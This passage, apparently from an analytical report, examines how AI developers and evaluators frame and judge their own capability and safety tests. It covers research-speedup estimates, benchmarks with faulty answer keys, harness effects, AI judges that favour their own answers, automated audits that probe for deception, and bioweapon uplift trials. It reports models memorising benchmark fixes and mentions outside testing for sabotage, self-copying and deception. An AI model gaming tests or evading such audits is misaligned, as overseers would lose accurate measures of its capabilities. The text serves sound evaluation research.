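In the main analysis, METR's alternative assumptions moved the estimate from 1.9 down to 1.1 or up to 2.9. Suppose they changed other estimates in the same proportions. A company with a central estimate of 4 would get results between 2.3 and 6.1, all above a threshold of 2, and a company with an estimate of 1.2 would get results between 0.7 and 1.8, all below it. A biased judge couldn't change the verdict for either company by choosing among these assumptions. But with an estimate of 1.9, the judge could defend either verdict using a reasonable method.

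Anthropic's flawed survey was therefore less of a problem in February than it would have been in August. When a model is far from a threshold, a hopeful judge with weak evidence can still reach the right answer. As the model gets closer, the verdict depends more on small choices, and the company has more at stake in making them.

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the data. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. Progress is then 2 times as fast as in the past, but only about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's statement in August, as Benzinga reported it, used the comparison without AI, while Cotra's account of the threshold uses the past.

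The baseline is also open to interpretation. METR's ran from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had a slow stretch during that period, its fastest earlier pace would be higher than the baseline. Raising the baseline by 20% would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6. But if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, the pace before AI was lower than the baseline and the ratio should be higher.

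It isn't clear which verdict a biased company would prefer. Admitting that AI has doubled the pace of research could attract regulators, but it could also impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. The speedup may well be hard to measure, which is also a reason to settle on a method before the result is close.

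### METR as framer and judge

METR also both framed the question and judged the answer in its own assessment. It chose the baseline, decided to concentrate on well-specified tasks and weighed the evidence. The headline figure was the judgement of most of the team, and the 80% was a subjective estimate. Some of the evidence came from asking Anthropic's staff what they thought was making them faster, the kind of source METR had criticised in February.

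METR often has to depend on what a developer tells it. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. A year earlier, METR used OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" to help confirm that its test results for GPT-5 weren't misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). An outside evaluator that writes the questionnaire decides some of the framing but still depends on the developer for the answers.

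Some evidence suggests that METR didn't simply find what it expected. Mowshowitz says its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Confirmation bias would have pushed people with those expectations towards a lower number. METR also published the alternative estimates that weakened its headline figure, including the 1.4, so readers who prefer a different method can see its result.

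Many people will have seen only the headline figure. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without giving a range or mentioning that the estimate was for well-specified tasks. It is less certain how far the finding extends to open-ended work, where someone has to decide what is worth trying.

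### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's threshold for this danger also requires a comparison that outsiders can't easily make. Under the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI employs the researchers and holds the records of their work, and it also decides whether a model meets that description.

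That framework was a revision of an earlier one. OpenAI replaced a broader category on model autonomy with the one on self-improvement and stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of risk. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such changes can be sensible, since a threshold written before anyone has seen the models may measure the wrong thing. But when the company that has to meet a threshold also rewrites it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it made the change because it learned something or because the old version was inconvenient.

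Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the critical levels in its policy, so that it has some warning. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but judged that the model hadn't reached the critical level. The company still made both decisions, but the public at least learned that the model was getting close.

Companies have also used their discretion to be cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under this approach, a company treats a threshold as crossed unless it can show otherwise. If Anthropic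 had done the same for research speed in August 2026, it would have treated that threshold as crossed, because it had privately said that a factor of 2 was plausible.

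## Benchmarks scored by the people who wrote them

Someone has to choose a benchmark's tasks, write the answer key, set up the test, decide how to mark the answers and pick which results to publish. An author who also acts as judge can bias the score at any of these steps, even though a benchmark score looks harder to argue with than a survey of 16 colleagues.

A developer that scores its own benchmark could have reason to tilt it in either direction. A developer advertising a model wants a high score, but one that has promised stronger safeguards for more capable models may prefer a low score on the same test. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks both to advertise its models and to decide what safeguards they need, and it warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed benchmarks can misrepresent safety cases.

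### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. The organisers tried candidate questions on AI models and removed any that a model answered correctly, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The research group Epoch AI notes that contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes.

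This filter keeps the exam hard, but it also favours bad questions. If the answer in the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will seem to have failed, so the question survives. Suppose contributors supply a wrong answer for a share w of their questions, and models correctly answer a share a of the rest. If no model happens to repeat a contributor's mistake, the share of surviving questions with a wrong answer is

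w ÷ (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

Suppose w is 5% and a is 80%, both invented values. Out of every 100 questions, all 5 with wrong answers survive, but only 19 of the other 95 do. About 21% of the questions in the finished exam then have a wrong answer in the key, even though contributors were right 95% of the time. That share is higher if the models are better at the time of filtering.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and did not remove the ones AI could solve, because they wanted problems typical of the field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. Authors who keep only the problems AI fails will tend to find that it struggles with physics, while those who don't filter this way may find that it has nearly mastered this kind of calculation.

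### Errors in the answer key

The actual error rate in Humanity's Last Exam seems to be high. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, most of them at Yale, check the exam's physics questions and five other physics benchmarks. For each apparent failure by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the physicists decided whether the question or answer key was faulty, the marking was wrong, or the model had made a mistake.

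| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Correct answer marked wrong | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |

Some of the marking errors were very basic. On PHYBench, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the answer key gave it as √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the marking program gave the model no credit.

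After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 Humanity's Last Exam questions that reviewers had called faulty, GPT-5.6 Sol's physics score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The original score was about 96 correct answers out of 202. The model had failed most of the deleted questions, and if it had failed all of them, deleting them would have raised its score to 96 out of 116, or about 83%. Whether the new score is accurate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the reviewers were right to call those questions faulty.

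On this benchmark and three of the others, the reviewers also checked only answers that had been marked wrong, so they could not find questions where a faulty answer key agreed with the model or where the marker had been too generous. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey was one-sided in the same way, because it went only to people whose answers suggested a more capable model.

The results for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are stronger evidence. Reviewers checked every question, regardless of the model's answer, and repaired faulty ones where they could. They kept 49 of the 50 questions, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. In general, these benchmarks probably do make models look weaker than they are. For a company using such scores to decide whether a model is dangerous, underestimating the model is more worrying than overestimating it.

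The makers of Humanity's Last Exam ran a bounty programme for finding errors until March 2025 and, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, removed every error that people had "correctly flagged". The makers decided which reports were correct, and the programme's terms, published by Scale AI, disqualified anyone who posted a question or error publicly. This rule had a good reason, since public questions can end up in training data, but it also hid disputes about the answer key from the public.

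The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. The score alone can't show how much of the missing 32% is due to the model's mistakes. Another group has published its own corrected set, HLE-Verified, and Ansari and colleagues note that scores rose substantially on that set too.

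Even specialists writing about their own research make mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra's answers, they thought it had failed several more problems than it had. They went back to the physicists who had written the problems, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

Chandra and colleagues could easily have left the original scores alone, and checking them was clearly better. But a disagreement between the physicist and the model seems to have prompted the check. If both made the same mistake, the model would get the mark and nobody would investigate. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

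After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found that two problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they changed the answer key to accept the conventions the models had chosen. The change was sensible, but they made it after seeing the models' answers. It can't have moved a score by more than four percentage points, because it affected only two of the 50 problems.

### A test that OpenAI repaired, used and retired

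SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source software project and scores the model's fix by running a set of tests. Some of the tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI then reported its own models' scores on the benchmark it had cleaned up, and its competitors reported theirs on it too.

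OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they judged 59.4% of the problems to be seriously flawed. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the model guesses that name.

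Of the 138 problems, 82 (59.4%) were unfair, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Progress may have seemed to slow partly because models had few fair problems left to solve.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An unfair question can therefore be useful evidence, because a model that gets it right has probably seen the answer.

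The 80.9% score was from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which means OpenAI had retired a test on which a competitor was ahead. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, but it showed that its own model had memorised fixes, as had Anthropic's and Google's, and it named specific flawed problems that readers can check without trusting its motives.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

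In OpenAI's second review, an AI-assisted process judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. They differed most over tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the AI-assisted process in 4.1%. This gap matters to anyone who plans to have AI check benchmarks, because weak tests inflate models' scores.

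### Who owns the questions

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, added later, covers research mathematics. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%, while other leading models scored less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

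In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of Epoch's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. The contract didn't stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them hadn't been told.

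OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal, as Epoch acknowledged in its reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. A developer that has the answers can also keep such a promise and still use them to choose between versions of a model or to adjust the software around it.

Besiroglu pointed to the held-out problems as a way to verify scores independently. But the problems weren't ready yet, as bruce noted on the Effective Altruism Forum and Epoch confirmed in its clarification, so they couldn't have been used to check the 25% score that OpenAI announced in December.

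The arrangement still exists, though more is now held back from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in 2026 OpenAI alone had access to all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If this access had helped OpenAI's models a lot, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see than on the others.

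| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on | Solutions OpenAI could see | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The gaps point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out. None of this suggests that OpenAI exploited its access, but the check could easily miss an advantage of five percentage points. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, the gap would have to reach about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

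OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a Tier 4 score of 98%. If that score covers all 41 private problems now in the tier, Astra missed only one. It must then have solved nearly all of the held-out problems, so access to the answers can't explain much of its score.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These errors got far less attention than the ownership dispute, but they could have distorted scores more than anything OpenAI is likely to have gained from its access. For a newer set of unsolved problems, Epoch promises on its *FrontierMath* page to sell everyone access to the marking software on the same terms.

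### The software around the model

Testing a language model requires software, called a *harness*, that gives the model each task, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. Whoever chooses the harness makes a framing decision that most readers of the score never hear about.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness minimal so that every company's models face the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the benchmark. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argued that the harness largely caused the low score. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it discarded the oldest moves once the record grew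 long. When they kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of discarding moves, the score nearly tripled.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra also come from ARC Prize, as reported by Mowshowitz.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, tested by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
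| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI and ARC Prize both have a reasonable case. The settings OpenAI added are the ones it uses in its own products, so the higher score is closer to what its customers get. But a company can't claim to have beaten its competitors if each one chose its own test conditions, which supports ARC Prize's position. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

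The problem arises when people repeat only one of the two scores. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, OpenAI's launch announcement led with the 99.9%, while ARC Prize published both figures the same day. ARC Prize now labels and reports both.

Astra's scores also varied with how much reasoning the testers asked it to do. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. Quoting the best run therefore makes the model look better by a much larger margin on the standard harness.

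### When an AI marks the answers

Essays, proofs and conversations are harder to mark automatically than numerical answers, so benchmark authors increasingly use another AI model to mark them. This creates a new kind of overlap, because the marking model, or a closely related one, may also have written the questions or the answers.

Researchers call the main worry *self-preference*, a judge model's tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers from others. Measuring it is tricky because a model's own answers may really be better. One method is to compare the judge with human raters:

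self-preference = (judge's score gap between own and other answers) − (human raters' gap for the same answers)

In an invented example, an AI judge gives its own answers 8.0 out of 10 on average and a competitor's 7.0, while people who don't know which is which give them 7.5 and 7.1. The judge's gap is 1.0 and the human gap is 0.4, so 0.6 is self-preference. Hiding the source from the human raters works like blinding in a clinical trial. Hiding it from the AI judge may not work, because models can recognise their own style. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own text from that of other writers about 74% of the time, and that training models to recognise their own text better made them favour it more.

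Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to control for the quality of the answers, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own too generously. Both also favoured answers from other models in the same family. This matters for developers, who often use one of their models to grade another.

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided human raters by using maths, coding and factual questions with checkable answers. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, since those answers were more often correct. But when a strong model got a question wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer. Making the judge reason at length before deciding reduced the problem. The models used as judges in these studies are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

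An AI judge can change a score in ways other than self-preference, and some may have a larger effect. Chandra and colleagues thought an AI judge would add its own errors, so they avoided using one and rewrote their problems so that every answer was a number. On CritPt, a benchmark of research physics, Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% on 56 of the 70 problems before repairing any of them. They didn't have the official answers, so they worked out their own and used a different marking system. The two scores cover slightly different sets of problems, but most of the 50-point gap seems to come from how each group marked the answers.

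A computer can check some mathematical proofs without any judgement. In Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 unsolved problems, Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, checks the answers. But each problem must first be translated correctly into Lean, and AI translated 18 of them. If a translation is wrong, Lean will check a proof of the wrong statement.

Safety tests are harder to mark than physics problems because they often have no agreed answer. Anthropic released a testing tool called Petri in 2025. In Petri, one model talks with the model under test and tries to provoke deception or other bad behaviour, and a second model scores the transcripts. Users can choose any models for these roles, and Anthropic has often used Claude for both when auditing its own models.

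If Claude models share a blind spot, the examiner may never try the relevant situation, and the judge may see nothing wrong if it comes up anyway. In the earlier simple model of an assessment, c and r would then both fall. Self-preference could add to this, but most studies of it measured the quality of ordinary answers, so the effect may differ in size when a model scores deception. The case for automated audits is that they can cover thousands of conversations, far more than people could read, and so find rare behaviour that a careful human would miss.

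OpenAI used a similar arrangement to find out whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, changing tactics as it went, and a judge model rated how much each one revealed. GPT-5 had the correct fixes, so its questions could have given the answers away. OpenAI used another judge to check for this in the strongest cases, and staff then read the examples it published. Readers can check these examples too, because they include fixes the models recalled verbatim, whereas a rating of how "deceptive" a conversation was gives readers much less to check.

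### Scores that outsiders have rechecked

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10% on FrontierMath, below the 25% that OpenAI had announced. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* presented the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmark claims. But Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of problems, since Epoch's own test covered 290 problems and an earlier version had 180. BusinessGhana reports that ARC Prize also said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before launch. So OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for a model that the public couldn't use.

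Other checks have supported the developer's claims. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own coding software. Sometimes developers give outsiders little to check. xAI graded its own model's answers to the USAMO, a proof-based contest for American school students, without much transparency, which Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* calls common practice.

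These are individual cases with different models and harnesses, so they can't show how far developers' scores usually exceed those of outsiders. Measuring that would require outsiders to rerun many developers' published evaluations, first with each developer's setup and then with a common one. The comparison would also need to separate the benchmarks a developer wrote from those it only used.

Authors who mark their own benchmarks can fairly argue that few other people could. The physicists who wrote the problems for Chandra and colleagues were the ones who recognised their own mistakes. Ansari and colleagues left 14 of the 70 CritPt problems unchecked, partly because they couldn't find enough experts in the right subfields. An independent judge who doesn't understand a question may defer to the answer key.

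Authors can also publish their tasks and let anyone rerun the test. This protects against false reporting, but a rerun mostly checks the scoring, not the questions. The Center for AI Safety's successful rerun was on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI later judged to be about 30% broken. Repeating the test gave much the same answer, including its faults, as with the 64 designs in the study by Landy and colleagues.

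Publishing the tasks lets outsiders inspect them, which is how people found many of the flaws in the SWE-bench family, but it also let models memorise the answers. FrontierMath's authors kept most of their problems private to avoid that, and announced only a year and a half later that about a third of the problems appeared to have fatal errors.

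## Red-team tests and the choice of threats to test

Before a red-team test, someone has to choose a threat model, starting with who the attacker would be. The designers then turn that threat model into tasks, recruit testers, limit their time and access, and decide how much help from the AI would count as dangerous. Any of these choices can determine the result before testing starts.

### Turning a threat into a test

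In May 2025 Anthropic published a trial of whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped novices plan a biological attack. Few developers had run anything similar. That July the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published a study of GPT-4 in January 2024. ("Uplift" means how much better people do with the model than without it.)

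Anthropic's system card describes the imagined attackers as people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The company focused on biological attacks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and set a separate, higher threshold for help to state weapons programmes. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own at the time and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. Readers could not have learned anything about chemical weapons from a reassuring score in this trial.

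Participants had to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Evaluators can score a plan without anyone handling a pathogen, but Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker proxies for a real attack, which also takes materials, practical skill and persistence.

Two outside firms supplied the participants. Each group had eight to ten people, with up to two days to work. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Removing the safeguards was the cautious choice, because it measures what an attacker could get by bypassing them.

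RAND, an American research organisation, ran a similar exercise with 15 teams of three. When some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features partway through, RAND added a team with a lot of experience of language models. That team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot, as Walsh (2024) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One team is weak evidence, but in a group of eight or ten, one or two unusually able people can shift the average a lot.

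### What counts as dangerous help

Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, but Anthropic set the thresholds. It used its own threat analysis to decide that risk would stay acceptable if people with Claude scored up to 2.8 times as high as people without it, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
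|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Opus 4 came in below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out danger, which was one reason for the model's stricter safeguards. From the same data, another judge could have declared the model safe because every participant made at least one critical mistake, so nobody had produced a workable plan. A third could have passed the model simply because its result was below the threshold.

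Anthropic had good reason to be cautious, because the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the control group's average. If that average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.8. In a control group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have lowered the average that much.

No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. Anthropic offered "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gap was 75. This did no harm in May 2025, when Anthropic was trying to rule out danger and only the lower threshold mattered. But anyone who waits for a ratio of 5 before warning of danger needs a control group that scores 20% or less, and the framer influences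 that score by choosing the tasks and the time limit.

A company also chooses what to compare its model with. Under its policy, Anthropic measures how much a model helps beyond what the tools available in 2023 offer. A company that compared its model with today's tools, including its competitors' chatbots, would probably find that it helps less. That would be a fair estimate of what one more release adds, but it would miss the combined effect of all the releases since 2023.

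### The argument over GPT-4

GPT-4 is outdated, and by June 2025 OpenAI expected some of its upcoming models to reach its high-risk level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). The dispute over OpenAI's study of GPT-4 still shows how much freedom a judge has once the scores are known.

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students worked on five research tasks. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. So outsiders did some of the framing and most of the marking, while OpenAI analysed the scores and drew the conclusion.

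On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

The difference was not significant because OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. A team that runs many tests will get some positive results by luck, so researchers often demand stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. Five measures on five tasks for two kinds of participant make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the cut-off to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

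The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that no statistical correction was needed, because the study was about whether a language model makes people more accurate, and total accuracy was the obvious thing to test. He thought OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

Marcus has the stronger argument, at least for a safety test. The correction guards against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. With 25 people in each group, an ordinary one-sided test has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.001, d would have to be more than 1.1 for the same chance of detection. OpenAI itself wrote that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm. Still, picking total accuracy after seeing the results would also have been a choice made by the people judging them. Marcus proposed a larger study with a single test registered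 in advance.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning, and on all five tasks more biologists reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coins landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few strong participants could have raised several results at once. On one task, four biologists reached 8 with GPT-4 and one did without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 17% of the time.

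OpenAI's choices about access also make it hard to compare the biologists' gains with the students'. The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard one. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists'. The biologists may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or only because their version refused less often. Everyone also had to finish within five hours, and GPT-4 couldn't browse the web.

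The marking rules also affected the scores. Walsh points out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, and so could score much like someone who knew nothing. The rule makes sense if an early mistake would end a real attempt, but less so if the attacker could notice the mistake and try again.

### When the threat model changes

By 2026 Anthropic already had safeguards meant to stop its strongest models from helping people with basic training make known weapons. The harder question was whether a model could significantly help an expert-backed team make a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

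More than a dozen specialists rated Claude Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated the ratings as a meaningful sign of danger if at least a third of the specialists had given a 4. The median was 2, only two biology specialists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Lowering the required mark to 3 probably wouldn't have changed the verdict, which makes it more convincing than one that depends on exactly where Anthropic set the threshold.

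Anthropic also asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. It would have called the result notable if the group using Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. The group averaged 4.3, and even the best protocol had two. People using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, but those using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, possibly because they could spread their 16 hours of work over four days instead of three.

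Anthropic had more room to interpret its wording than its numbers. The company acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams "significant help" by making them more productive in general. It said this wasn't the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the policy. That may be right, but the company was explaining what its threshold meant when its model had arguably already crossed it. Two months later it judged that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold either, but called the decision "a much less clear judgment". It thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which an outsider would struggle to distinguish from significant help.

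A judge can also treat a temporary result as lasting. In 2025 an organisation called Active Site tested whether language models helped novices do laboratory work and saw little benefit. One explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice. If tacit knowledge was the whole barrier, better models wouldn't help novices much, but if bad advice was part of it, the reassuring result may no longer hold.

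Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn biosecurity specialists against relying on attackers' inexperience. Both articles come from the biosecurity group SecureBio, so they aren't independent of each other. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that experts disagreed about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. A framer will treat a good written plan as a minor worry if they assume tacit knowledge gives a lot of protection, and as most of the danger if they don't.

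### What outside testers are asked to do

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can confirm a developer's work by rerunning tests or checking the reasoning, probe the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer's staff lacks.

Outsiders who confirm a result work within the developer's framework, so they mainly check the answer to a question the developer chose. They may still notice a gap in the tests, particularly if they first list possible harms themselves. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models closer to one may also need independent methods. This is sensible, but the developer's own tests usually determine how close a model seems to be.

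Testers who choose their own methods may not choose which threat to test. A biologist who writes every prompt can still be answering the developer's question about novices and known pathogens. METR and Apollo Research more often bring their own concerns. METR studies whether models could automate AI research, copy themselves without permission or sabotage their developers' work, and Apollo studies whether models deceive people in pursuit of hidden aims. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* records that METR has also tested some models, including DeepSeek-R1, with no company involvement. In those tests METR can choose the questions, but it lacks the access a developer could give.

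A Future of Life Institute comparison shows how much the scope of testing before release varied among models from 2025.

| Model | Outside testers | Subjects | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including METR, Apollo and two government institutes | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, deception, sabotage, AI research and ways round safeguards | Two to three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo | Misalignment, such as deception and self-preservation | Not given |
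| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Autonomy, cyberattacks, weapons and harm to society | Three to five weeks |
| Grok 4 | Unnamed | Not given | Over five weeks |

The comparison found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The outside testing it does list also differs from model to model. Both groups it names for Sonnet 4.5 looked at misalignment, so their work did not check Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons.

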